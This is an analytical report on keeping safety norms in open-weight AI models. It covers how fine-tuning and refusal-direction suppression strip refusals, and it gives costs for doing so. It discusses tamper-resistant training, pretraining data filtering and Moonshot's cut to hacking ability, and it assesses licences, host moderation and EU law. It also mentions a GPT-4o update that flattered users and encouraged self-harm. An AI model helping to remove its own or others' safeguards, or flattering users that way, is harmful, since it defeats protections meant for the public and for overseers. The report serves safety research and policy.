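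Harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so a developer can't separate good fine-tuning from bad by looking at the examples. Legitimate users therefore have a reason to want some resistance. A company that turns a model into a tutor wants to keep its refusals and won't search through 40 combinations of settings to remove them. Maini and colleagues' result is directly useful to that company because their model learned mathematics and mostly continued to refuse. In TamperBench, a defense called CRL reduced the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, though it made almost no difference against malicious attacks. Rosati and colleagues also distinguish preventing accidents, where slower training can help, from stopping a determined attacker.

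### How much more does removal cost?

No safeguard in a downloaded model can be made impossible to undo, because someone with enough data and computing power can always retrain the model. The most a defense can achieve is to make removing the safeguard take as many resources as building a new model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sets a similar aim for tamper-resistant training, which should bring the resources needed for removal closer to those for full retraining than to those for a few steps of fine-tuning.

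The evidence supports only the weaker claim that safety training can be made harder to remove, and the measured increase is small. Rosati and colleagues' figures suggest that TAR made an attacker take between three and seven times as many steps. If removing safety training from an undefended model costs $200 (one team spent less than that on a 70-billion-parameter model) and a defense multiplies this by seven, the attacker pays $1,400. If 10,000 people download the result, the cost per user rises from 2 cents to 14 cents.

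The locks on films failed for the same reason, with the same exception. An extra $1,200 may deter a person working alone who can't find a copy that has already been altered, perhaps because the model is new or few people use it. For a popular model, the delay protects the refusals only until the first altered copy appears, which Russinovich reports usually takes days.

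## Can designers leave out the ability instead of forbidding its use?

Refusal training leaves a dangerous ability in the model and makes the model less likely to use it. A developer can instead try to keep the ability out by removing the relevant material from the training data. Film studios had a similar choice between scrambling a disc and leaving a scene off it. Anyone who broke the scrambling could watch everything on the disc, but they couldn't recover a scene the studio had left off.

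A released model keeps refusing only as long as the people who have its weights choose not to remove the refusal. Leaving knowledge out of the model relies less on their cooperation, because anyone who wants to add it has to find it elsewhere and train the model on it. The protection this gives depends on how hard it is to restore the ability and on whether the model really lacks it, since the model might infer the missing knowledge from the rest of its training data.

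### A model that never read the papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. They tested what the models had learned with the same public set of biosecurity questions that Tamirisa and colleagues had used for TAR.

The filter had two stages. A language model first listed telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and a program searched the training text for documents that contained at least two of them. These made up 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. Words like "pathogen" also appear in harmless articles, so a small second model could read the flagged documents and put those back. It used less than 1 percent of the computing power that training did.

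In the stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search had found. In the milder version, they used the second stage for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, which cut the share of documents discarded from that portion from 9.36 to 4.96 percent.

A model can score well on multiple-choice questions without having learned the subject. On the original question set, always picking the longest answer would get 46 percent right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also wrote a harder version that never showed the model the choices together. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects, common sense and reading did not drop. But the filter also removed a lot of harmless text, and O'Brien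 and colleagues acknowledge that standard tests may miss some effects of removing it.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own business is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident, though it could accidentally undo a model's training to refuse requests.

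The filtered models could still use dangerous material that somebody gave them. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models hadn't read the papers in training, but they did well when the prompt included the abstract because they could still understand what they read.

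People who already have the right paper need less help from a model, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can connect a model to a search engine can also search for themselves. This is only partly reassuring, because many people who can find a technical paper can't understand it. A company that hosts its model can leave sensitive knowledge out of the model and give only trusted users access to a library of papers that contain it. But anyone who has downloaded a model can give it whatever papers they like.

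### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning starts from a finished model and trains it to do badly on a chosen subject. It takes far less compute than repeating pretraining and can work just as well until someone tampers with the model. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder version. But it quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on the Wikipedia articles. RMU, an unlearning method that Tamirisa and colleagues tested alongside TAR, also failed after fine-tuning.

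O'Brien and colleagues suspect that training a model after it has learned something rarely changes how the network stores that knowledge. Unlearning resembles the palimpsest that Joerges and Czarniawska described, because scraped parchment often keeps traces of the old text. A filtered model is closer to unused parchment, because the material was taken out of the data before training.

The two methods can complement each other. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts in their prompts, which filtering couldn't do, while filtering held up much better against fine-tuning. No defense that O'Brien and colleagues tried, including the combination, withstood someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts. Training the filtered models on false biology, which the researchers had hoped would add protection, often raised their scores, perhaps because it made them familiar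 with the subject's vocabulary.

Later work has made filtering more precise and harder to reverse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which reduced medical ability just as much and harmed other abilities less. The effect grew with model size, and in the largest models filtering made learning about medicine take 7,000 times as much computing power. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with steps during pretraining that made medical text less probable. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text in fine-tuning as one that had only been filtered. Both papers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and neither measured the effect on weapons knowledge.

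Removing text can also make the developer's model less capable. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text rather than dangerous text, and finds that with enough computing power, training works best with no filter. Large models trained for a long time can make use of even poor material. If the same holds for safety filters, a leading developer loses useful training data whenever a crude word search discards a harmless document, so the precision of the second stage matters.

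### What Moonshot left out

Biology suits filtering because a model can write programs and letters without knowing much about viruses. Attacking computers, however, takes many of the same skills as programming them. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to leave out the ability to attack computers while keeping the ability to program them.

In its launch post, Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of its earlier K3 post-trained with much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. In the post's cybersecurity section, summarized by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot reports that the ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. For the open release, it removed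 both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot also trained a version with the security material left in and compared it with the released model on its own test, which used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The version with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0 percent. K3 had solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

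The additional training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security material included and by 47.7 points without it, so leaving it out cancelled about a sixth of the gain. It also doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But a model that succeeds four times in five is still very useful to an attacker, who can try another flaw after failing at one.

One explanation is that repairing programs and attacking them take overlapping abilities. Both a programmer fixing a crash and an attacker have to work out how a program can reach a state its author never intended. A developer can remove exercises labeled as security from training, but a model good enough to repair large programs will still have learned much of what an attacker needs. If so, Moonshot could not have lowered the score much further without making the model a worse programmer.

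The timing may also explain some of this. K3.1 Pro began as K3, whose pretraining was already complete, so whatever K3 had learned about attacks was still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues left their material out from the beginning. Moonshot's comparison is therefore good evidence about removing such material late, but weak evidence about leaving it out from the start. Nobody has published an experiment that does the latter for hacking at this scale, and it would be expensive.

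K3's weakness at hacking may have been accidental. The American government's science adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so such outputs would contain few examples of them. If that is right, another company's external filter caused the weakness, and a few months of mostly general training removed most of it.

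Results from other testers show a similar rise on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent in tests by the American and British governments, reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) lists K3.1 at 74.7 percent, although the two teams may not have run the test in the same way.

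Other companies can also add an ability that a developer leaves out, as Cognition, an American company that sells coding agents, shows. It trained K3 further to build SWE-2, which scored 36.1 percent on ExploitBench, and later SWE-2.1, which scored 80.0 percent, more than K3.1. Cognition wanted a model that was better at programming and useful to defenders, and it added safeguards before offering the model to customers. The training tasks included cybersecurity, but Cognition attributes much of the progress in coding to work on general problem solving and long tasks, and says this work also improved the model's hacking.

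According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot wants to avoid releasing weights that extend the limits of what any model can do in cyberattacks. An open rival from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test, and K3.1 Pro scored above that before the removal and below it afterward. Judged against other models, the 9.5-point drop was enough, even though it left most of the ability in place.

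### How much would a tampered model add?

People can add abilities to a released model, so its scores on the day of release may understate what it can be made to do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find the upper limit for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before its release. They imagined an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

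OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its abilities intact. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking contests. The comparison models had all come out by August 2025 and have long since been surpassed, so the results describe only what gpt-oss would have added to the abilities available at that time.

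The altered gpt-oss beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and lost on the others. In outside biology tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It barely improved at hacking, and no version solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither altered version reached the company's "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat.

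The study measures the harm that a release adds to what attackers can already do, which is the right comparison for a company deciding about one model. Wallace and colleagues warn that if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look harmless while the total risk climbs. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, but it used its best training methods only on its own model, which if anything made gpt-oss look more dangerous than its rivals.

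Wallace and colleagues found little benefit from filtering. OpenAI had reduced several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet the model did as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. The most likely reason for the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* is that a model can still learn a subject from half the papers on it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, also suspect that the details of the filter explain the difference, but find precise comparisons difficult because developers publish little about what they removed. Wallace and colleagues also did not try restoring the missing documents, so their upper limit may be too low.

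A later study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), was less favorable to filtering. It examined models trained on biological sequences instead of prose, including Evo 2, whose developers had filtered its training data. Fine-tuning could restore harmful abilities. Even without fine-tuning, the researchers could predict virulence from Evo 2's internal activity about as well as from that of a model trained on unfiltered data. Related organisms have related sequences, so the remaining data may have been enough to infer much of what was missing.

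Wallace and colleagues noticed that gpt-oss mostly failed at hacking for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach, and concluded that specialized training couldn't help much. Fifteen months later, Cognition trained for long tasks, and hacking performance improved too. A worst-case test therefore goes out of date as training methods improve, even if the weights never change. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats such tests as a necessary step before release, and Cognition's result is a reason to repeat them afterwards.

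### Norms that need more than ignorance

Filtering the training data worked for O'Brien and colleagues, but Maini and colleagues had found that a model trained only on the safest text lost its refusals more easily than an ordinary one. O'Brien and colleagues tested further versions of Maini's models and also found no consistent benefit from filtering. They suggest that the results differ because the norms forbid different things. A model can lack the exact facts needed to make a weapon, which appear in a small share of documents, but it needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request.

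Casper and colleagues similarly report in their review that filtering out a whole scientific or engineering field gives durable protection, while filtering for toxicity, willingness to comply or narrow scientific topics does not. They leave open whether a developer can separate offensive hacking from defense, and Moonshot's small drop suggests that this will be hard.

| Norm | What the model would have to lack | Can a developer leave it out? |
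|---|---|---|
| Don't help make biological weapons | Specialized facts | Largely, though a holder can supply documents |
| Don't help attack computers | An understanding of how programs fail | Only in part, because programmers need it |
| Don't make sexual images of a real person | Her likeness | Yes, but anyone with photographs of her can add it |
| Don't harass people | Ordinary language | No |
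| Don't deceive people | The ability to state a falsehood | No |
| Treat people fairly | The ability to treat them differently | No |

This approach is hard to apply to the norms in the last rows, and honesty is the clearest example. A model that knows the right answer can also give a wrong one. Removing knowledge would make matters worse, because the model may fill the gaps with confident guesses. Fairness also requires knowledge, since a model that had read nothing about discrimination would struggle to notice it. For these norms, the developer has to shape what the model tends to do, and anyone with the weights can change that.

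A government could also use this method to remove every account of a massacre from a model's training data. Users would then have no refusal to notice or remove, and an analyst would have to compare the model with one trained elsewhere to read its script. Perplexity could undo DeepSeek's political refusals partly because accounts of the censored subjects were easy to find. Filtering works best when the removed material is hard to find elsewhere, which is more true of weapons research than of history.

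The solar lighting kit, whose makers deliberately left out a separate switch, is the closest match among the physical objects discussed so far. The missing switch restricted everyone, whether or not they agreed, but an owner with some tools could have added one. A speed bump lasts longer because it is part of a public road, which drivers can't dig up unnoticed. Someone who holds a copy of a filtered model controls all of it and can alter it unnoticed.

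### The price of relearning

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. The models still resisted at that point, so relearning would cost more. They think most of the expense would be in obtaining good text. The biosecurity documents belong to a collection that cost over $200,000 to produce, including its tests. The researchers estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help, and more for material that is actually dangerous.

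Computing cost grows with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text. Suppose someone wants to retrain a model 100 times as large as O'Brien and colleagues' and needs 10 times as much text. Computing then costs $100,000 instead of $100. If the text costs $50,000, the total is $150,000. Now suppose the price of computing halves every year. After three years, computing costs $12,500 and the total is $62,500, most of it for text. Cheaper computing can't bring the total below the $50,000 spent on text. This calculation is rough, and its numbers are invented apart from the $100, but it shows why a method like Glarou and Jaggi's could matter, because needing 20 times as much text is a serious obstacle when the text is rare.

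Training text may also get cheaper. Wallace and colleagues have already used o3 to produce some of their biology training material. But this helps an attacker only if another available model has the missing knowledge, and then the attacker could often just use that model.

Falling prices also make it cheaper to train the model again from scratch. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost $6.3 million at $3 an hour. If prices halve every year at the same rate, somebody could repeat the training without the filter for about $790,000 after three years, and for less if training methods improve. A filter therefore gives temporary protection, which weakens as the model ages.

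As with removing refusals, one person can pay to restore a missing ability and share the altered model. Split among 10,000 users, $150,000 is $15 each. But the people who share altered models are often novelists, hobbyists or users tired of needless refusals, and few of them need the biology that O'Brien and colleagues left out, so fewer people would pay to restore it. Hacking ability, by contrast, has many legitimate buyers, and Cognition restored it in the course of ordinary business. Even in biology, an attacker has no reason to pay for relearning if another developer has released an equally capable model without the filter.

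## Who can uphold a norm once the weights are public?

Monteiro and Hanseth argued that a script gets much of its strength from what surrounds an object, such as training, manuals and career paths. The electricity company in the Ivory Coast, for example, had agents and district totals to back up its meters. A downloaded model has surroundings too: its maker decided how to publish it, it comes with a licence, a company usually runs the website that hosts it, and its user lives in a country with laws. Each gives somebody a chance to uphold a norm that is no longer built into the weights, if they can find out about a breach and respond to it.

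### Rules in the licence

A responsible-AI licence, or RAIL, lets people use, copy and alter a model but forbids certain uses. Anyone who passes the model on must pass on the prohibitions too. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) sorted these prohibitions into 22 kinds and found that almost all the licences had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Some companies, including Google and Meta, write their own licences for their open-weight models.

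These are accompanying terms in Akrich's sense, like the contract that forbade users of the solar lighting kit from calling a local electrician. They can cover conduct that a model's refusal can't. A model that ranks job applicants receives only the applications and the request, but a clause against discrimination applies to whatever the employer does with the ranking.

Enforcing the clause is harder. The licensor has to learn of the breach, find out who is responsible and decide that a lawsuit is worth the money. The licensor can't see what someone does with the model on a private computer. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) argues that developers lack good ways to check whether people keep to such clauses.

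Use of the licences also rose quickly and then fell. In September 2022 only 0.54 percent of the model collections on Hugging Face used an OpenRAIL licence, a common type, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). By January 2024 RAIL licences covered 24 percent of the collections that had any licence, partly because of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2025 *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* put their share of models at 12.1 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for ordinary open-source licences, which don't restrict use. The counts may not have used the same base, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

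### How the rules get lost

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed 9,112 popular models into the software that people built with them. They searched GitHub for Python programs that named one of the models, checked that the program ran it, and read the project's licence files. In 35.5 percent of the links between a model and a project, the two licences conflicted. In 84.9 percent of these conflicts, the model's licence restricted its use and the project's licence was permissive. Only 0.4 percent of the links from a use-restricted model led to a project whose licence also restricted use.

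These figures are a better measure of how often licence notices are lost than of how often rules are broken. A program that names a model and fetches it from Hugging Face when needed may not have passed on the model at all. A permissive licence on the programmer's own code doesn't free anyone from the model's terms. Much of the pattern probably comes from a habit of choosing permissive licences, because 81.5 percent of the projects that used proprietary hosted models also had them. Two other tables of licence conflicts, applied to the same stage, gave rates of only 1.1 and 3.2 percent. Jewitt and colleagues reply that conventional tables don't cover use restrictions.

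A lost notice still matters because someone who installs the finished program may never learn that the model inside it came with prohibitions, just as a hotel manager's sign has no effect on guests who never pass it. Programmers rarely had to drop the model's terms, since Jewitt and colleagues' software could find a licence that respected them in 86.4 percent of the conflicts. Many of these terms seem to be lost unintentionally, just as ordinary fine-tuning unintentionally weakens a model's refusals.

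The drift also affects altered models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 2 million models and found that when people altered a model and changed its licence, they tended to replace a restrictive licence, such as Google's Gemma licence, with a more permissive one.

Copyleft licences, which require changed versions to stay under the same or compatible terms, survived much better in Jewitt and colleagues' data. About a quarter of the links from a copyleft model led to a copyleft project. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that a group of programmers chooses copyleft for its own work. If so, the terms lasted without enforcement because the people building on the models agreed with them.

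A licence can also give a host grounds to act, including in cases that few people who recommend use restrictions have in mind. In 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face removed models related to Xi Jinping, China's leader, including one called "XiJinPing Singing". *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that Hugging Face staff cited Section 4 of the underlying project's licence. The company first blacked out its public record of the request. After press coverage, it revealed part of the record and said the request had come from the rightsholder.

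### What a host can see

Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million models in September 2026, when the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Hugging Face is therefore the organization best placed to limit the spread of altered copies, particularly as 20 accounts supplied most of the downloads that Sokhansanj counted. The EPA concentrated on the sellers of diesel defeat devices for the same reason.

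Hugging Face has rules it could use to uphold a norm. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a tracker's record of the policy as of August 2026, uploaders must minimize the risk that people will use their files to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The policy also forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and restricts content designed to disrupt or break into computer systems. Hugging Face can remove files and close accounts. It may also moderate other kinds of content as the technology develops, though ConductAtlas notes that the policy gives no criteria for doing so.

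In practice, Hugging Face leaves much of the work to users. According to its *Moderation* page, anyone who reports a model starts a public discussion about it. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it would intervene in disputes only when necessary. It also said that models are harder to moderate than static content because a moderator has to foresee what people might do with them.

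In November 2026 Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but still hosted many others whose makers had removed the safeguards. The marketing may be why it removed that one. An altered general-purpose model can help an attacker even if nobody designed it for attacks, so a rule about design leaves its status unclear. GitHub has a comparable rule about sexual and extremist material, and considers a project's configuration and marketing, among other things. Rules like these are easiest to apply to people who advertise what they are doing, and an uploader can rewrite a description in a minute without changing the weights.

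A host could test models instead of reading their labels, but on a site this large even a low error rate would produce many mistakes. Suppose a test catches all of the 6,500 or so models labeled as altered and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 30,000 harmless models, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. Unless someone reviewed every flagged model, the host would remove harmless ones.

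Casper and colleagues describe two techniques that could help a host recognize an altered copy under a new name. Developers can hide an identifying pattern, called a watermark, in a model's weights, but fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also infer a model's parent by comparing weights. This works for pairs of models, but mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and the method doesn't yet handle models with several parents. Neither technique would find a copy that its owner never publishes.

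Hugging Face can see more when a model runs on its own servers. It hosts small applications called Spaces, which people use through a web page without downloading anything. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics studied Spaces for editing images and set up some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73 percent were sexual, and most of those asked to undress or sexualize a real or apparent person. Only 3 percent of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output. Of nine leading image models it tested, seven complied with a simple request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture.

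It is hard to blame the low figure for output checks on open weights, since a filter on a Space would work much as it does on any hosted service. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically found Spaces capable of making such images. The prototype tested whether detection is feasible and did not measure how many harmless applications a full-scale version would flag. Still, the result suggests that Hugging Face could enforce more of its policy than it does.

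When one host removes files, users often move them to another. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced that it would ban models of real people. Its users organized on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer then sent Hugging Face a list of links to such models for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The company deleted some of them, left others up, and didn't ban the prolific uploaders the article mentioned. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the site still hosted many similar tools.

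The payment processors had more effect on Civitai than its critics did, because the site needed them. A company that rents out computers has similar leverage over people who want to run a model too large for their own machine. It knows who pays, although it may not know what the customer runs. Companies that sell access to models know more, since they choose which models to offer, and ordinary resellers seem mostly to leave out altered ones. None of these companies has leverage over someone running a model small enough for a laptop.

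### Europe's rules for the maker

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), the provider of a model uploaded to a site like Hugging Face is the developer who uploaded it, not the site. Providers must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

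Releasing a model openly removes some of this work. *Article 53*, the European Commission's online text of the provision, exempts developers from writing the documentation if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence. Such a licence must let people use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines would disqualify a licence that forbids commercial use or requires separate permission above a certain number of users. They do allow narrow, proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, so a developer can include a carefully written use clause and still qualify for the exemption.

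The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model as posing it. Providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't lift any of these duties, and a developer can't avoid the classification by arguing that its safeguards are good. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission can enforce the rules with fines from August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

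Several of the duties fit a hosted service better than a downloadable file. The Commission expects providers to reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, but the provider of an open-weight model can't do this for copies that other people hold. Guarding the file against theft also achieves little when anyone may download it. The duties therefore have the most effect before release, when the developer can still test, filter or delay.

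### Europe's rules for whoever alters it

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model can become a provider too, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than the one-third threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, so a third is 700,000 hours, or $2.1 million at $3 an hour. One team stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, less than a ten-thousandth of that. The method that suppresses the refusal direction needs no training run. Under this test, a hospital that spends $3 million adapting a model to its scans could take on legal duties, while the publisher of the most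 popular uncensored copy would have none.

The Commission chose computing power as its measure because it expects modifications that use a lot of it to change a model substantially. That is reasonable for abilities, which usually take a lot of training to add, but removing refusals takes little computing power and can matter more. The guidelines describe the threshold as "indicative", and they aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with authority. The Commission could therefore argue that uncensoring a powerful model significantly changes its systemic risk, but so far it has stressed that most people who fine-tune models will have no such duties. A hobbyist who gives a model away might also fall outside the law because it covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

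The guidelines do leave someone responsible when a small modification removes a model's refusals. Part of their justification for the threshold is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of small ones, and removing refusals is among the most predictable. On this reading, the maker of a powerful open-weight model should assess it as though the refusals were already gone, as OpenAI did when it tried to estimate the worst an attacker could do with gpt-oss.

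European law is stricter about sexual images. In June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to a ban on AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, AI Forensics reports. The ban applies from December 2, 2026, and also covers systems whose makers failed to take reasonable precautions against such images. Because it depends on a system's purpose and safeguards, it can apply no matter how little computing was used to alter a model. The ban is too new to know how well it works. Sharing such images is illegal in Britain and the United States, but when Transformer published its 2026 article, neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing the tools. Britain had passed one but not yet put it into effect.

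### Before the weights are public

The maker has the most control before anyone else holds a copy. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's hosted models, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for every user. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn.

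There are several arrangements between these two.

| Form of release | What the maker can observe | What the maker can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted only | Requests, answers and accounts | The model, for every user at once |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Also the examples that customers train on | The original and customers' altered versions |
| Split between the user's computer and the maker's | When the model runs, and part of what it processes | The part on the maker's computer, which it can also switch off |
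| Download for approved users | Who received a copy, and whatever they report | Future copies only, though it can contact the people who have one |
| Full release | Download counts and whatever people publish | Future versions, which nobody has to install |

In a staged release, the developer moves down this list over weeks or months and stops if it finds something alarming. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer who offers fine-tuning as one of these stages might let customers train on whatever they like, in order to see realistic misuse before the weights are out. People planning a serious crime have good reason to wait for the full release, when nobody will be watching, so staging is more likely to reveal faults that show up in ordinary use and misuse by people who are careless or don't expect to be watched.

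In the split arrangement, users hold most of the model and the maker can still turn it off, but the two computers have to exchange data for every token, which slows everything down. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct the part the maker keeps, and nobody knows how much the maker has to hold back to prevent this. Another proposal is to publish the model in encrypted form so that it works only on inputs the maker has prepared. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times as large.

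Limiting downloads to approved people is much simpler. The Commission accepts reasonable identity checks as compatible with an open-source licence, provided they don't unfairly discriminate, for instance by nationality. But a single approved person can get around the checks by passing the file on.

Few developers seem to use these safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded open-weight language models from 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, and one, for gpt-oss, covered tests of deliberate tampering. None mentioned staged release, tamper-resistant training or ways to trace copies. Developers may do more than they report, but Casper and colleagues also think companies have little commercial reason to invest in such safeguards.

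One unsolved problem they describe is proving how a model was trained, which matters to businesses that want a copy with its refusals intact. In principle, a developer could supply a cryptographic proof that a model went through particular safety training, or that its training data excluded certain material. For models with billions of parameters, producing such a proof still takes far too much computation.

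### The case for letting go

Supporters of open release can argue that the maker's loss of control is an advantage. The power that let OpenAI withdraw a harmful version of GPT-4o would also let a company withdraw a model that a hospital depends on, raise its price, or change its answers because a government asked. Nobody can do any of this to a downloaded copy. Huang makes a related argument, that open weights spread control of AI among many companies and institutions. More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that all these organizations would need, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

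Open weights also make independent safety research possible. Researchers needed access to models' internal workings to find the refusal direction, and to discover that many models learn to refuse mainly in their opening words. Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a release that let outsiders study a model close to the frontier. They add that some developers of open-weight models use legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety testing. The legal terms will restrain university researchers, whose lawyers take them seriously, but not criminals.

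The controls can also protect bad norms. If hosts had to remove every model that had been trained to drop its maker's refusals, they would have to remove Perplexity's version of R1, which answers questions about Tiananmen Square. To spare it, someone would have to decide which refusals deserve protection, and Hugging Face's handling of the Xi Jinping models gives little reason to trust a company to decide well under pressure. It is also unclear how much danger open weights add, since people can misuse hosted models too, and Casper and colleagues leave that question open.

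These arguments are strong against rules that would forbid people to alter models or require permission to publish them, but they don't justify everything that hosts now allow. Hugging Face could delete every model built to make fake nude images of a particular woman without harming a university or a small business, and its own policy already requires this. The arguments also allow for a delay before public release. A developer could let approved researchers test a model for three months first, and the public would still end up with a copy that nobody can take back.

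Norms are hardest to uphold for a model whose abilities are dangerous in a few people's hands and useful in everyone else's. A licence doesn't bind those few in practice, a host can't see what they do, and European law mostly puts responsibility on the original maker. Supporters of openness can fairly answer that the same is true of many useful things, but that answer is weaker the more damage one person could do. Casper and colleagues want open release to continue with better safeguards. They want the safeguards partly because they expect that a backlash could otherwise deprive the public of the benefits of open models.
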